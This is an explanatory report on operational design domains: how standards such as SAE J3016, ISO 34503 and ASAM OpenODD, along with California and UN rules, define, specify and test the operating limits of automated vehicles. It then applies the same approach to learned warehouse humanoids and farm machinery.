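# Operational design domains for learned robots: setting, testing and documenting the limits of use

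## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated machine is designed to work. For a driverless shuttle, it might be one fixed route, in daylight, below a certain speed. The makers promise nothing about how the machine will perform outside those conditions, and it should detect when it has left them and come to a safe stop.

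The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. A car that can steer itself on a dry motorway may be unable to do so on a snowy lane, so saying that it "drives itself" means little without saying where and when. Most later definitions copy or adapt the wording in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which the engineering association SAE International wrote with the international standards body ISO. J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

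An operational design domain records the conditions a maker designed a machine for, which may be narrower or wider than those it can handle. SAE International notes that a maker may set the limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, in which case the machine could do more than its domain allows. The definition also doesn't prevent a maker from mistakenly setting a domain wider than the machine can manage. All the conditions must be met at once, so a vehicle on the right road in the right weather is still outside a daylight-only domain an hour after dark.

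The idea also applies beyond cars. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, extends the definition to any AI system and gives mobile robots as an example, where the domain might require that no people enter the work area. As an invented example of such a robot, this report uses a humanoid that carries totes, the plastic boxes warehouses use to move goods, from one part of a building to another. Its behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules, and its domain limits conditions such as floor friction, light and payload.

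### Driving task, levels and fallback

J3016 classifies driving automation by how the human driver and the system divide the driving task. This task covers all the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the task and supervises the rest. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole task while it is switched on.

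The upper three levels differ in what happens when the system cannot go on. J3016 calls the response the fallback, and either a relevant failure or an exit from the ODD can trigger it. A Level 3 system alerts a person, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on that person to take over. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself, and nobody aboard needs to respond. The fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to a depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings. A Level 5 system also performs the fallback itself, but it has no ODD and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

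Readers can tell little about how capable a machine is from its level of automation unless they also know its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but SAE International points out that a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is much more demanding technically.

This scale does not apply to humanoids, but the concepts of fallback and minimal risk condition do. Reaching a stable state is more complicated for a machine on two legs, which has to keep balancing to stand still, than for a car, which is stable once parked.

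J3016 is less helpful on the moment of exit, because it does not clearly separate leaving the domain from the system's decision that fallback is needed. In one of its examples, a Level 3 car's domain requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the car continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead. This need not count as an exit, because the system determines when a change calls for fallback. For safety work, an ODD exit is better understood as the moment when actual conditions leave the domain, whether or not the machine detects it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance on assuring autonomous systems, separates the exit from its detection. Developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show enough safety inside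 the domain, they may have to narrow it.

### Four sets of conditions

People often use "the ODD" loosely for different kinds of conditions. The widest is the operational domain, which is everything the machine could meet where people use it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE's wording never relates the ODD to this larger set and leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined.

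Shakeri's fix starts with attributes, such as road type or speed. If the attributes A₁ to Aₙ can take values from the sets D₁ to Dₙ, the operational domain is the set of all combinations of values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. The ODD is the subset in which the designers engineered the system to operate safely. (The word "safely" is an addition; SAE's definition has only "function".) The written specification, which is separate from both, is a finite list of statements about attributes, each of which is true or false at a given time and place. By this reasoning, the attribute list in ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard, describes the operational domain, although people commonly call it an ODD taxonomy.

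The worked example is a car that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. In symbols, this becomes road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, speed < 60. The formula changes the speed limit slightly, because "up to 60" includes exactly 60 and "speed < 60" excludes it.

Two further sets of conditions concern evidence. One is the conditions in the training data, and the other is the conditions in which somebody has tested the machine. Either may differ from the ODD. A single attribute, air temperature, can illustrate this for a hypothetical delivery robot that drives on the pavements of one town.

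| Set of conditions | Range | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | −15 to 38 °C | The town's weather |
| ODD | 0 to 30 °C | The maker's decision |
| Training data | 8 to 35 °C | The season in which the maker recorded data |
| Tests | −10 to 25 °C | The test programme |

All four overlap only between 8 and 25 degrees. From 0 to 8 degrees, the robot is allowed to work and has been tested, but it has no training data. From 25 to 30 degrees, it has training data but has not been tested. The training data also extend to 35 degrees, where the maker has ruled out use, perhaps because of the battery. The tests extend well below freezing, where the maker has also ruled out use.

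The order of sizes depends on these particular numbers. A cautious maker who declared 10 to 20 degrees would have an ODD smaller than the range covered by either the data or the tests. One who declared 0 to 38 would permit operation between 35 and 38 degrees, which neither the data nor the tests cover. Training in a simulator at 50 degrees would exceed any temperature the town can reach. By definition the ODD lies within the operational domain as a whole, but it can extend beyond the conditions at a single site. In a cooler town that never passes 20 degrees, a third of the original ODD would go unused.

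### Learned policies and distribution shift

In robotics, a policy is whatever turns sensor readings into actions. In an older machine, a programmer writes the policy as explicit rules, such as not lifting a load that exceeds the limit. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match recorded demonstrations or score well in simulation.

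Anyone who can read the programmed rule can find the limit in it, but a network has no line of code that shows where it stops working. It returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and the output has the same format whether or not the action is sound. The network's limit depends on the data and on all the adjusted numbers together, and engineers have to find it largely by experiment. Programmed machines have unstated limits as well (a rule that assumes a clean camera lens fails with a dirty one), but an engineer can usually read the rule, list its assumptions and work out what would break them.

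A learned policy usually passes its limit through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, illustrates this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Suppose the data form two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A damp road falls between them, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen road lies far outside both. A dry road with oil or sand on it can occur in ordinary use, but so rarely that the data happen to miss it. Stating only a range leaves out such gaps. The delivery robot's "8 to 35 degrees" could include thousands of hours of data at 15 degrees and almost none at 30.

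A situation can be new even when every element in it is familiar. Koopman contrasts a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding up a stop sign on a loose pole. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs. At the fixed sign, the car stops and then goes once the way is clear, but with the road worker it has to wait until the worker turns the sign.

Failure may come without warning because machine learning "tends to be over-confident" in these situations, according to Koopman. A robotaxi carries on when it should call a remote assistant, and Koopman considers detecting such moments far from solved. This evidence comes from road vehicles. A warehouse robot's policy is also based on finite data, so we should expect the same weakness, but we would need measurements on robots to know how often it causes trouble.

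Opinions differ on whether more data can solve the problem of unfamiliar cases. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats them as resolvable, for example by adding specific samples to the data set or altering existing ones to imitate expected disturbances. Koopman is more doubtful, arguing that the supply of rare cases is endless for practical purposes and that retraining on a known one sometimes fails. Koopman cites press coverage from March 2026 of a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman suggests that the cause is systems that learn the entire path from sensor to steering in one piece, but calls this speculation.

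The best argument for giving a learned machine an explicit domain is that it reduces the range of conditions the data must cover. Fraunhofer reasons that more unexpected situations can arise in a more open environment, while narrower conditions make it easier to handle everything relevant, provided the data represent those conditions well enough. Defining a domain does not establish that they do.

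### Nominal scenarios, edge cases and corner cases

A nominal scenario is a test in ordinary conditions, well inside the ODD. The term is fairly settled, and the United Nations' draft guidance on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, includes nominal situations alongside critical situations and failures.

Sources define "edge case" and "corner case" differently. In BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an edge case is one rare but plausible parameter value, and in BSI's *Corner case* (2020), a corner case combines two or more. An earlier definition by Koopman, reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), describes an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. A corner case, in that definition, combines normal operating parameters, as when an icy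 road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway occur together. Koopman's more recent essay counts as an edge case anything under-represented in the training data, even a common object. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* uses "corner case" in roughly that sense and divides corner cases into new objects in a familiar-looking scene and shifts that affect the entire sensor input, as fog might.

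ARCADE's *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021), from a European project on automated driving, identified two schools of thought on edge cases. One deduces them in advance by systematic analysis, while the other considers them unforeseeable by definition, so that monitoring vehicles in use is the only way to find them. A team can hope to finish its list of edge cases before launch only if it takes the first view, since on the second no list is ever complete.

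For a machine with a written domain, the most practical way to define edge and corner cases is by the domain's limits. An edge case has one attribute at or near its limit. A corner case has several attributes near their limits at once, or combines them in a rare way. For the invented humanoid, carrying the heaviest permitted tote on a dry, bright floor is an edge case. Carrying the same tote on the most slippery permitted floor, in the dimmest permitted light, is a corner case. Every attribute is still within its range, so the robot is inside its ODD, but it may fall. BSI's first definition of a corner case described this danger, with each value within the system's capabilities but the combination challenging them.

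### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Machine safety, which covers equipment such as presses, saws and forklifts, has two older terms for the same concern. Intended use is the use for which the maker supplies the machine, as described in the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a warehouse worker might stack a second tote on the humanoid's first to save a trip. Although an ODD describes conditions rather than people's behaviour, this misuse is also an ODD exit if the second tote takes the payload past its limit.

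J3016 addresses misuse only briefly. It notes that the manufacturer defines the proper use of a feature, and that systems that monitor the driver can counter misuse, including complacency from over-reliance. But it assigns roles by how the feature is designed, regardless of how people behave, so a person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still classed as the user who is ready to take over. Under the machine-safety tradition, the manufacturer should plan for this, because people with nothing to do predictably doze off.

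## How the domain is specified and used for automated vehicles

Suppose a company plans to run driverless taxis in one district of a city. It has to write down which roads, weather and traffic it is designing the cars for. The methods for doing this are most detailed for road vehicles, and regulators have begun to attach legal duties to the resulting description. The taxi example is invented, but its limits on rain and speed come from illustrations in the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023).

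The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. Organisations other than manufacturers also write ODDs. For example, a city council could include one in a tender for a taxi service to state the conditions that any bidder's vehicles must handle. ISO calls the conditions at the place of deployment the target operational domain. If these include anything outside the taxi's ODD, such as snow in January, the company needs a plan for it, usually a fallback.

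### Choosing the attributes

ISO 34503 sorts attributes into a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, even if its state changes, so traffic lights and lifting bridges belong there. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles and lighting, and also data connections. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle itself. For the invented taxi, the company might begin like this:

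| Branch | Attribute | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | One mapped district, except its port |
| Scenery | Road type | Local streets and the distributor roads that feed them |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Less than 2.5 mm per hour |
| Environmental conditions | Snowfall | None |
| Environmental conditions | Lighting | Daylight, or night with street lamps on |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, vans, buses, cyclists, pedestrians |
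| Dynamic elements | The taxi's own speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, up to 40 km/h in rain |

The writer chooses the level of detail, but under ISO 34503, naming an attribute high in the hierarchy also includes everything beneath it. If the company had written only "rain", it would have declared the taxi fit for rain of any intensity. A system that can handle only light rain needs a numerical limit, such as the 2.5 mm in the table, which is ISO's example.

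A declared zone likewise includes everything inside it unless the writer excludes something, which is why the table has to mention the port. Drawing a boundary on a map (geofencing) is therefore only the start of a specification. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) say in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* that validation also takes far more than a geofence.

ISO 34503 also sets requirements for how to write the entries. Statements can include something, exclude it or make it conditional on something else. Non-programmers should be able to read them, and the boundaries should be objective, which rules out terms like "good visibility". A company may add attributes that the standard lacks, as long as it puts them in the right part of the hierarchy, justifies them and doesn't contradict the existing ones.

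The table lists the cyclists the taxi may meet but not what they do. A scenario adds behaviour and events to part of the ODD. For example, "local street, daylight, cyclists present" is part of the ODD, and it becomes a scenario when a cyclist swerves around a parked van just as the taxi begins to overtake. One small part of an ODD can therefore yield a great many scenarios, ranging from easy to close to impossible.

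The ISO standard does not include basic procedures for testing each attribute or requirements for monitoring attributes while the vehicle drives. For instance, it does not specify how to produce 2.4 mm of rain per hour on a test track, or how accurately the taxi must measure the rain. It does state that testing should cover operation inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, for example by checking that the system will not switch on outside the domain. The vehicle or a dispatcher must also be able to compare current conditions with the written ones.

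The ISO standard also leaves the limits themselves to the manufacturer. Two companies could follow it and declare very different domains for similar cars. Following the standard shows that a company has described its domain clearly, but it is not evidence that the car is safe there.

### The British guidance

The British standards body BSI published a list of attributes, PAS 1883, in 2020, which contributed to ISO 34503. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to ISO 34503, adding examples and more explanation of the grammar and removing content that the ISO standard had superseded. According to its scope, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time. It also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders.

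The company has to state the period and area over which it measures rain, or the same shower can count as both inside and outside the domain. Suppose that 2 mm of rain falls on the district in an hour. The taxi is within its limit of 2.5 mm per hour if the rain is measured over the full hour. But if all of it fell in ten minutes, the rate during those minutes was 12 mm per hour, nearly five times the limit. A weather station two streets away may also have recorded no rain.

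The guide is meant to support monitoring, but like the ISO standard it does not cover monitoring requirements or basic test procedures.

### Writing a conditional rule

In the last row of the table, the permitted speed depends on the rain. ISO uses the same two speeds, 70 and 40 km/h, to illustrate how attributes can depend on each other. A rule like this is easy to state in English, but a computer needs a more exact form.

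Shakeri's formal notation provides one. The writer can join statements such as "rainfall < 2.5" with ∧ ("and") or reverse them with ¬ ("not"). Shakeri leaves conditional rules for future work, but these two symbols are already enough to express one. "If it is raining, drive at 40 or less" means the same as "never have rain and a speed above 40 together". With rainfall in millimetres per hour and speed in kilometres per hour, a short specification for the taxi is:

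Spec = (zone = district) ∧ (rainfall < 2.5) ∧ (speed ≤ 70) ∧ ¬(rainfall > 0 ∧ speed > 40)

The remaining rows of the table would add further terms in the same way. If OD stands for the operational domain, and x for one combination of attribute values, then:

ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true}

To check whether the taxi is inside its domain, the software puts the current values into the formula. ISO and Shakeri both call these values the current operational domain. Here are three situations, all in the permitted district:

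| Situation | Rainfall | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry morning | 0 mm/h | 65 km/h | Inside |
| Drizzle | 1 mm/h | 55 km/h | Outside, until the taxi slows to 40 km/h |
| Downpour | 6 mm/h | 30 km/h | Outside at any speed |

The drizzle example shows why a list of separate ranges is not enough. One millimetre of rain is within the rainfall limit and 55 km/h is within the general speed limit, but the combination is excluded. The taxi can return to its domain by slowing down, but in a downpour it has to begin its fallback because it cannot change the rainfall.

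The formula also makes no allowance for the time a car needs to slow down. If the taxi is driving at 65 km/h when rain starts, it is immediately outside its domain, because it cannot lose 25 km/h instantly. Moderate braking, at 2 metres per second squared, would take about three and a half seconds. ISO lets the writer attach a time to a limit, and gives the example of a boundary at two minutes of heavy rainfall. The company could allow ten seconds for slowing down, or require the taxi to forecast the rain and brake beforehand.

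The other fault appears when the shower ends. Rainfall returns to zero, so the formula immediately permits 70 km/h again, although the road is still wet. Rainfall is the right attribute if the limit is lower because raindrops disturb the sensors. If the reason is longer braking distance, the company should have written a rule about the road surface instead. The formula is equally valid in both cases, so someone has to record why each limit exists.

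### When the specification is silent

No specification lists every condition, so readers need to know how to treat those it leaves out. Unlisted conditions are excluded if the specification is restrictive and allowed if it is permissive.

The distinction is central to OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs in a form that computers can process. It comes from ASAM, a non-profit association of carmakers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes that sets standards for automotive development and testing. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. Engineers can use it to write the same domain in different formats, such as a spreadsheet or a structured text file.

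In the earlier concept paper for the language, ASAM explains the two modes with a blank specification, which contains only a list of attributes and a mode. In permissive mode the vehicle may operate in every condition on the list, and in restrictive mode it may not operate at all.

The taxi's table has no row for lane width, which ISO 34503 includes under scenery. In permissive mode, the taxi may therefore enter a lane of any width. ASAM's example is a lane of 1.5 metres, which is too narrow for an ordinary car. Permissive mode is risky because nobody notices such an omission until the taxi meets the missing condition.

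In restrictive mode, the same omission means that no lane width is acceptable, so the taxi cannot leave the depot. The company will find that mistake on the first day, but it will take longer to find omissions of things the taxi rarely meets. The table doesn't list horses, for example, so a police horse puts the taxi outside its domain even if the taxi could have passed it easily. The taxi then has to begin its fallback and perhaps stop in traffic, which is also risky.

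After enough needless stops, the people maintaining the specification will be tempted to replace their careful entries with broad ones, such as "all animals" or "all weather". ISO's rule is that a broad entry includes everything beneath it, so the specification then becomes permissive in practice, whatever its declared mode.

A restrictive default is still the better choice for a machine that can injure people, since an omission is more likely to cause a stop than a collision. The concept paper adopts a mixture, in which writers state inclusions and exclusions explicitly and can attach exceptions to either. It also requires a definite answer for every situation, so a vague term such as "heavy rain" needs a measurable definition. One of ASAM's examples defines it as more than 5 mm per hour in drops over 1 mm across.

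Whatever the default, the vehicle must be able to detect which conditions it is in. Shakeri notes that a vehicle may be unable to measure some attributes, such as smoke. A restrictive specification excludes smoke unless it is listed as permitted, but a taxi that cannot detect smoke will still drive into it.

### California's permits

In California, manufacturers include the ODD in their applications to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The department finalised new rules on 28 April 2026 that cover heavy lorries for the first time, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules do not change.

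Manufacturers test first with a safety driver aboard, then without a driver, and only then apply to operate commercially. Mishra (2026) reports for Reuters that each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires makers of light vehicles to certify that they covered the distance with a safety driver on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain".

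For the invented taxi, 50,000 miles in dry weather would not meet that condition, because its domain includes light rain. A wider domain requires more kinds of testing, which gives the company a reason not to claim conditions it doesn't need. Total mileage is only a rough measure of how much testing covers each part of the domain. If 5 per cent of ordinary driving were in rain, 50,000 miles would include 2,500 in rain, and perhaps only a few hundred in rain after dark.

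Lorry makers can count up to 400,000 miles driven outside California if they drove them in a comparable ODD and can supply equivalent safety data, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. With a shared list of attributes, the department can compare the two domains row by row instead of debating whether one state's roads are generally like another's.

A permit also limits the manufacturer to the domain it described. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the proposed rules treats a new business address as a basic update, while a change to the ODD needs substantive review before approval. For driverless testing, the changes that require a modified permit include new road types, new areas, different operating hours, and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed.

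### Orders from police and emergency services

Officials can also change where a vehicle may drive while it is on the road. Under the California rules, emergency officials can send an electronic message that declares an "avoidance area", such as the streets around a fire. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that automated vehicles must leave the area at once and stay out, and that companies that don't comply risk having their permits suspended. The rules' emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

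An avoidance area is a legal limit that does not depend on what the taxi can handle. The streets, weather and traffic there may all still satisfy the taxi's ODD specification. The company could check for avoidance orders separately, or add them to the ODD under the "dynamic zones" that ISO provides for traffic management and mobile roadworks. If it adds them to the ODD, it has to choose the fallback carefully, because a taxi that stops where it is whenever it leaves the ODD would obstruct the firefighters when the order was to leave.

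Detours cause the opposite problem, because an official may send a vehicle somewhere it wasn't designed to go. The department's statement of reasons gives the example of a heavy lorry that police or highway officials divert off a motorway after an incident. According to the statement, the new route may lie outside the ODD, and the lorry may then need to move to a minimal risk condition. But a lorry that parks at the closure could block the traffic that the detour was meant to clear. The maker needs a plan for this before launch, perhaps a wider domain that includes likely detours, or a driver who can reach the lorry quickly.

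Even the California DMV uses the term loosely. Its rules ban heavy automated lorries from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except, in the words of its *Final Statement of Reasons*, "when accessing their operational design domain". The department seems to mean the network of main roads where a lorry does most of its work. Under the usual definition, though, a lorry on its way to its ODD is still outside it and should not be driving itself, so the ODD must also include any access road that the lorry drives autonomously.

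### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

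Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day. The global technical regulation has no such date because each country decides through its own procedures whether to use it. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global regulation does not automatically change American law.

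According to Sidley's account, the draft technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users it includes. These categories correspond closely to ISO's three branches. Manufacturers must then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its intended scope.

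The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes a precise ODD more important, because the authority has no fixed test to apply. For the invented taxi, an assessor could ask for evidence that it drives safely in 2 mm of rain per hour. The assessor would not ask for the same evidence about snow, but could ask what happens if snow starts during a trip.

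A guidance document for both texts is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments, with the final proposals due by January 2029.

### The completeness objection

These legal uses assume that a written list can describe the conditions well enough, which Koopman and Fratrik give good reason to doubt. They set out to list everything that a developer might need to validate, including operating conditions, objects, events, manoeuvres and faults, but accept that any such list "is unlikely to be complete". They offer theirs as a starting point for a public master list.

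A careful engineer might miss many of Koopman and Fratrik's entries. Their other road users include funeral processions, street festivals, farm animals and endangered species, and they also list low-flying aircraft and cargo that spills into traffic. The University of York's summary of the paper also mentions social norms, the age of the vehicle's information about roads and signals, and the frequency of rare but permitted things such as toll booths and police traffic stops. The taxi's table doesn't cover frequency, so its entry permitting pedestrians applies equally to a street with two pedestrians and a street full of people leaving a stadium.

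Under the formal definition, the formula receives only the values of the listed attributes, so two situations with the same values always get the same answer. If the company's list has no attribute for objects falling from above, a quiet street and the same street beneath a collapsing scaffold produce identical values, and the formula classifies both as inside the ODD. A restrictive default doesn't solve this, because it can exclude only what the listed attributes can describe. Passing an ODD check therefore cannot prove that a situation is safe.

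ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment. ASAM aims for relative completeness, which means that the writer makes a decision about every attribute on a particular version of the list, though the list itself can never be finished. Reviewers can check this, but not whether a specification covers the whole world.

Even an incomplete list helps establish what the company is responsible for, though courts may decide liability on other grounds. If the taxi hits a cyclist at 35 km/h in light rain, the company cannot argue that the conditions were unsuitable, because it declared them suitable. If the taxi crashes in snow, the company has to explain why the car was still driving. Responsibility for unlisted conditions depends on the type of specification. A permissive specification includes them in the domain, so the company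 has promised that the car will drive safely in them. A restrictive one excludes them, so the company has promised that the car will detect them and stop safely.

That advantage disappears if the company can redefine the domain after a crash. A manufacturer might claim that glare from a low sun was never part of the domain, although the document specifies only "daylight". The most practical protection is a dated version held by a regulator, as with California's permits, so that later changes are visible. The fallback duty also weakens this excuse, because the taxi should have recognised and responded to a condition outside its domain.

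The list also helps engineers plan tests. They can test just below, at and just above the rainfall limit of 2.5 mm. They can also tag each scenario with its attributes to find combinations that no scenario covers, such as rain with darkness. But the number of combinations soon becomes too large for any test programme to cover. Only 20 attributes with three values each give 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, so engineers would have to choose which to test even if the list were complete.

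Because of this objection, a company cannot claim that a vehicle is safe just because it is inside its written domain. The company can still use the ODD as a record of what it has considered, promised and tested. When a taxi meets something that the ODD lacks, the company can add an attribute for it, decide whether to permit it and work out which earlier tests still apply.

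## Specifying the domain of a humanoid or mobile robot

Much of the taxi's table would also work for a robot. A warehouse has scenery such as aisles and doors, environmental conditions such as light and dust, and dynamic elements such as people and forklifts, so a robot maker can keep ISO 34503's three branches and its rules for writing entries. But a taxi's only job is driving, so a road ODD covers little else. A humanoid walks in order to do other work, which its specification also has to cover.

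The specification needs an entry for the task, because carrying totes to a conveyor and unloading a lorry may need different limits even in the same building with the same lighting. It also has to describe the size, weight and centre of mass of the objects the robot handles, and whether their contents can shift. Unlike a driverless taxi, which should never touch a pedestrian, a robot might hand someone a tote, so the maker has to state whether the robot may touch people, and which people.

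Floor conditions affect legged robots more than wheeled ones. A taxi can roll over a cable cover 2 centimetres high that a walking robot may catch its foot on. The specification needs separate entries for stairs, thresholds and gratings. It also needs one for balance, because a two-legged robot can fall if it switches off.

If staff give a learned policy spoken or typed instructions, their wording is an operating condition, much as lighting is. The policy may have been trained on "put the tote on the lower shelf" but never on "stick that one down the bottom". The camera's position also matters, because the training images were taken from a particular height and angle. If a knock tilts the camera by 3 degrees, an object 2 metres away appears about 10 centimetres from its true position. The robot may then be working in conditions that its training data never included, even though nothing in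 the building has changed.

### The agricultural precedent

Farm machinery has the same problem, since a tractor also drives to do another job. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adapts ASAM's OpenODD to tractors and harvesters. The group is from the farm-machinery maker CLAAS and two German universities.

Farm driving differs from road driving in three ways. First, farm equipment has unusual dimensions, and a towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide. A humanoid's outline changes whenever it reaches out or picks something up. Second, farm work changes the field as it proceeds, much as a humanoid changes its surroundings when it empties one rack and fills another. Third, farm machines usually travel at 20 km/h or less, so they can stop within a short distance. A humanoid is slower still, but low speed helps it less because it has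 to keep its balance while it stops.

Felske and colleagues add a process category to the ODD to describe the work being done. Each entry has a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition. For example, the crop is 70 cm high, the cutter bar passes through it, and the crop is then 20 cm high. They likewise add a seventh layer to an existing six-layer model of road scenarios, for processes that permanently change the other six layers.

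The same form suits the warehouse humanoid. At the start, its hands are empty and its camera can see the floor in front of its feet. The trigger is lifting a tote. Afterwards, the robot carries up to 12 kg in front of its body, and the tote may hide the floor where it is about to step. The robot's own work changes payload and visibility together, dozens of times an hour, but a plain list of attributes would include both without showing this connection.

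Felske and colleagues then check the ODD by inventing scenarios and comparing them with it. If a scenario falls outside the ODD, or part of the ODD has no scenario, they change one or the other and start again. Their first example is a tractor that cultivates stubble fields by itself. The initial ODD includes all fields in Europe. They limit the gradient to 10 per cent after considering a scenario in the foothills of the Austrian Alps, and exclude snow-covered ground after considering another. In a later round, they reduce the area to Germany because they judge that collecting data on every condition in Europe would be too complex. After a scenario with dense fog, they set a minimum visibility of 50 metres.

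One of the changes is a mistake that robot makers could easily repeat. It excludes people of 2 metres or more from the ODD, on the assumption that the software might mistake a very tall person half hidden at the edge of the field for a tree. But tall people will not know about the exclusion, and nothing keeps them out of the field. If the tractor does mistake one for a tree, it cannot detect that it has left its ODD and has no reason to stop. An exclusion protects people only if the machine can recognise the excluded condition or somebody at the site can prevent it.

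The second example, a combine harvester, accounts for people better. Its first ODD allows people in the field only inside other machines, but the scenarios then include a walker with a dog and a crowd of spectators with umbrellas. Felske and colleagues conclude that nobody can effectively keep such people out under normal conditions. They therefore add people on foot to the ODD, so the harvester must cope with them.

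The examples are simplified, and the group did not try the method on a real machine. The check ends when nobody can think of another scenario that would change the ODD, so the result depends on the participants' imagination. It is still a quick way to find omissions. For the warehouse, half an hour would probably produce a freshly mopped aisle, a dock door open to the afternoon sun, and a lorry driver who comes in for a signature.

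### Where robot standards draw their limits

No published international safety standard yet covers a humanoid that carries totes in a warehouse. BSI describes this gap in its notice of a proposed new standard and says companies are already using such machines. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. The ISO 10218 standards cover industrial robots but leave out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry.

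ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels, and any number of arms. The standard covers their use only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

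The draft standard excludes robots that a person steers the whole time, robots that people ride or wear, road vehicles, floor cleaners, and machines that fly or swim. For the robots it covers, it still omits some hazards, including those of extreme climates and freezers, underground use, explosive atmospheres, special hygiene requirements, and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. If the warehouse had a frozen-food aisle, the humanoid's maker could not rely on the standard for the hazards of working there. A robot within the standard's scope may still be unable to walk on a dusty floor, and the maker has to find and document such limits.

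ISO 25785-1 is a committee draft, which the responsible committee is reviewing. An earlier ISO catalogue entry, *Robotics — Part 1*, lists it as a working draft in June 2025. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. Industrial mobile robots that stay upright without power will have their own standard, ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*. It is a working draft and expressly excludes robots that balance actively.

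In a shop or a hotel, the same humanoid would come under the rules for service robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft revision of ISO 13482, covers personal and commercial service robots and excludes industrial, medical and military robots, as well as any robot faster than 20 km/h. The formal comment period on the draft closed in November 2024. Its table of contents resembles a list of ODD attributes, with headings for instability during travel and while carrying loads, sensing the travel surface, and environmental conditions.

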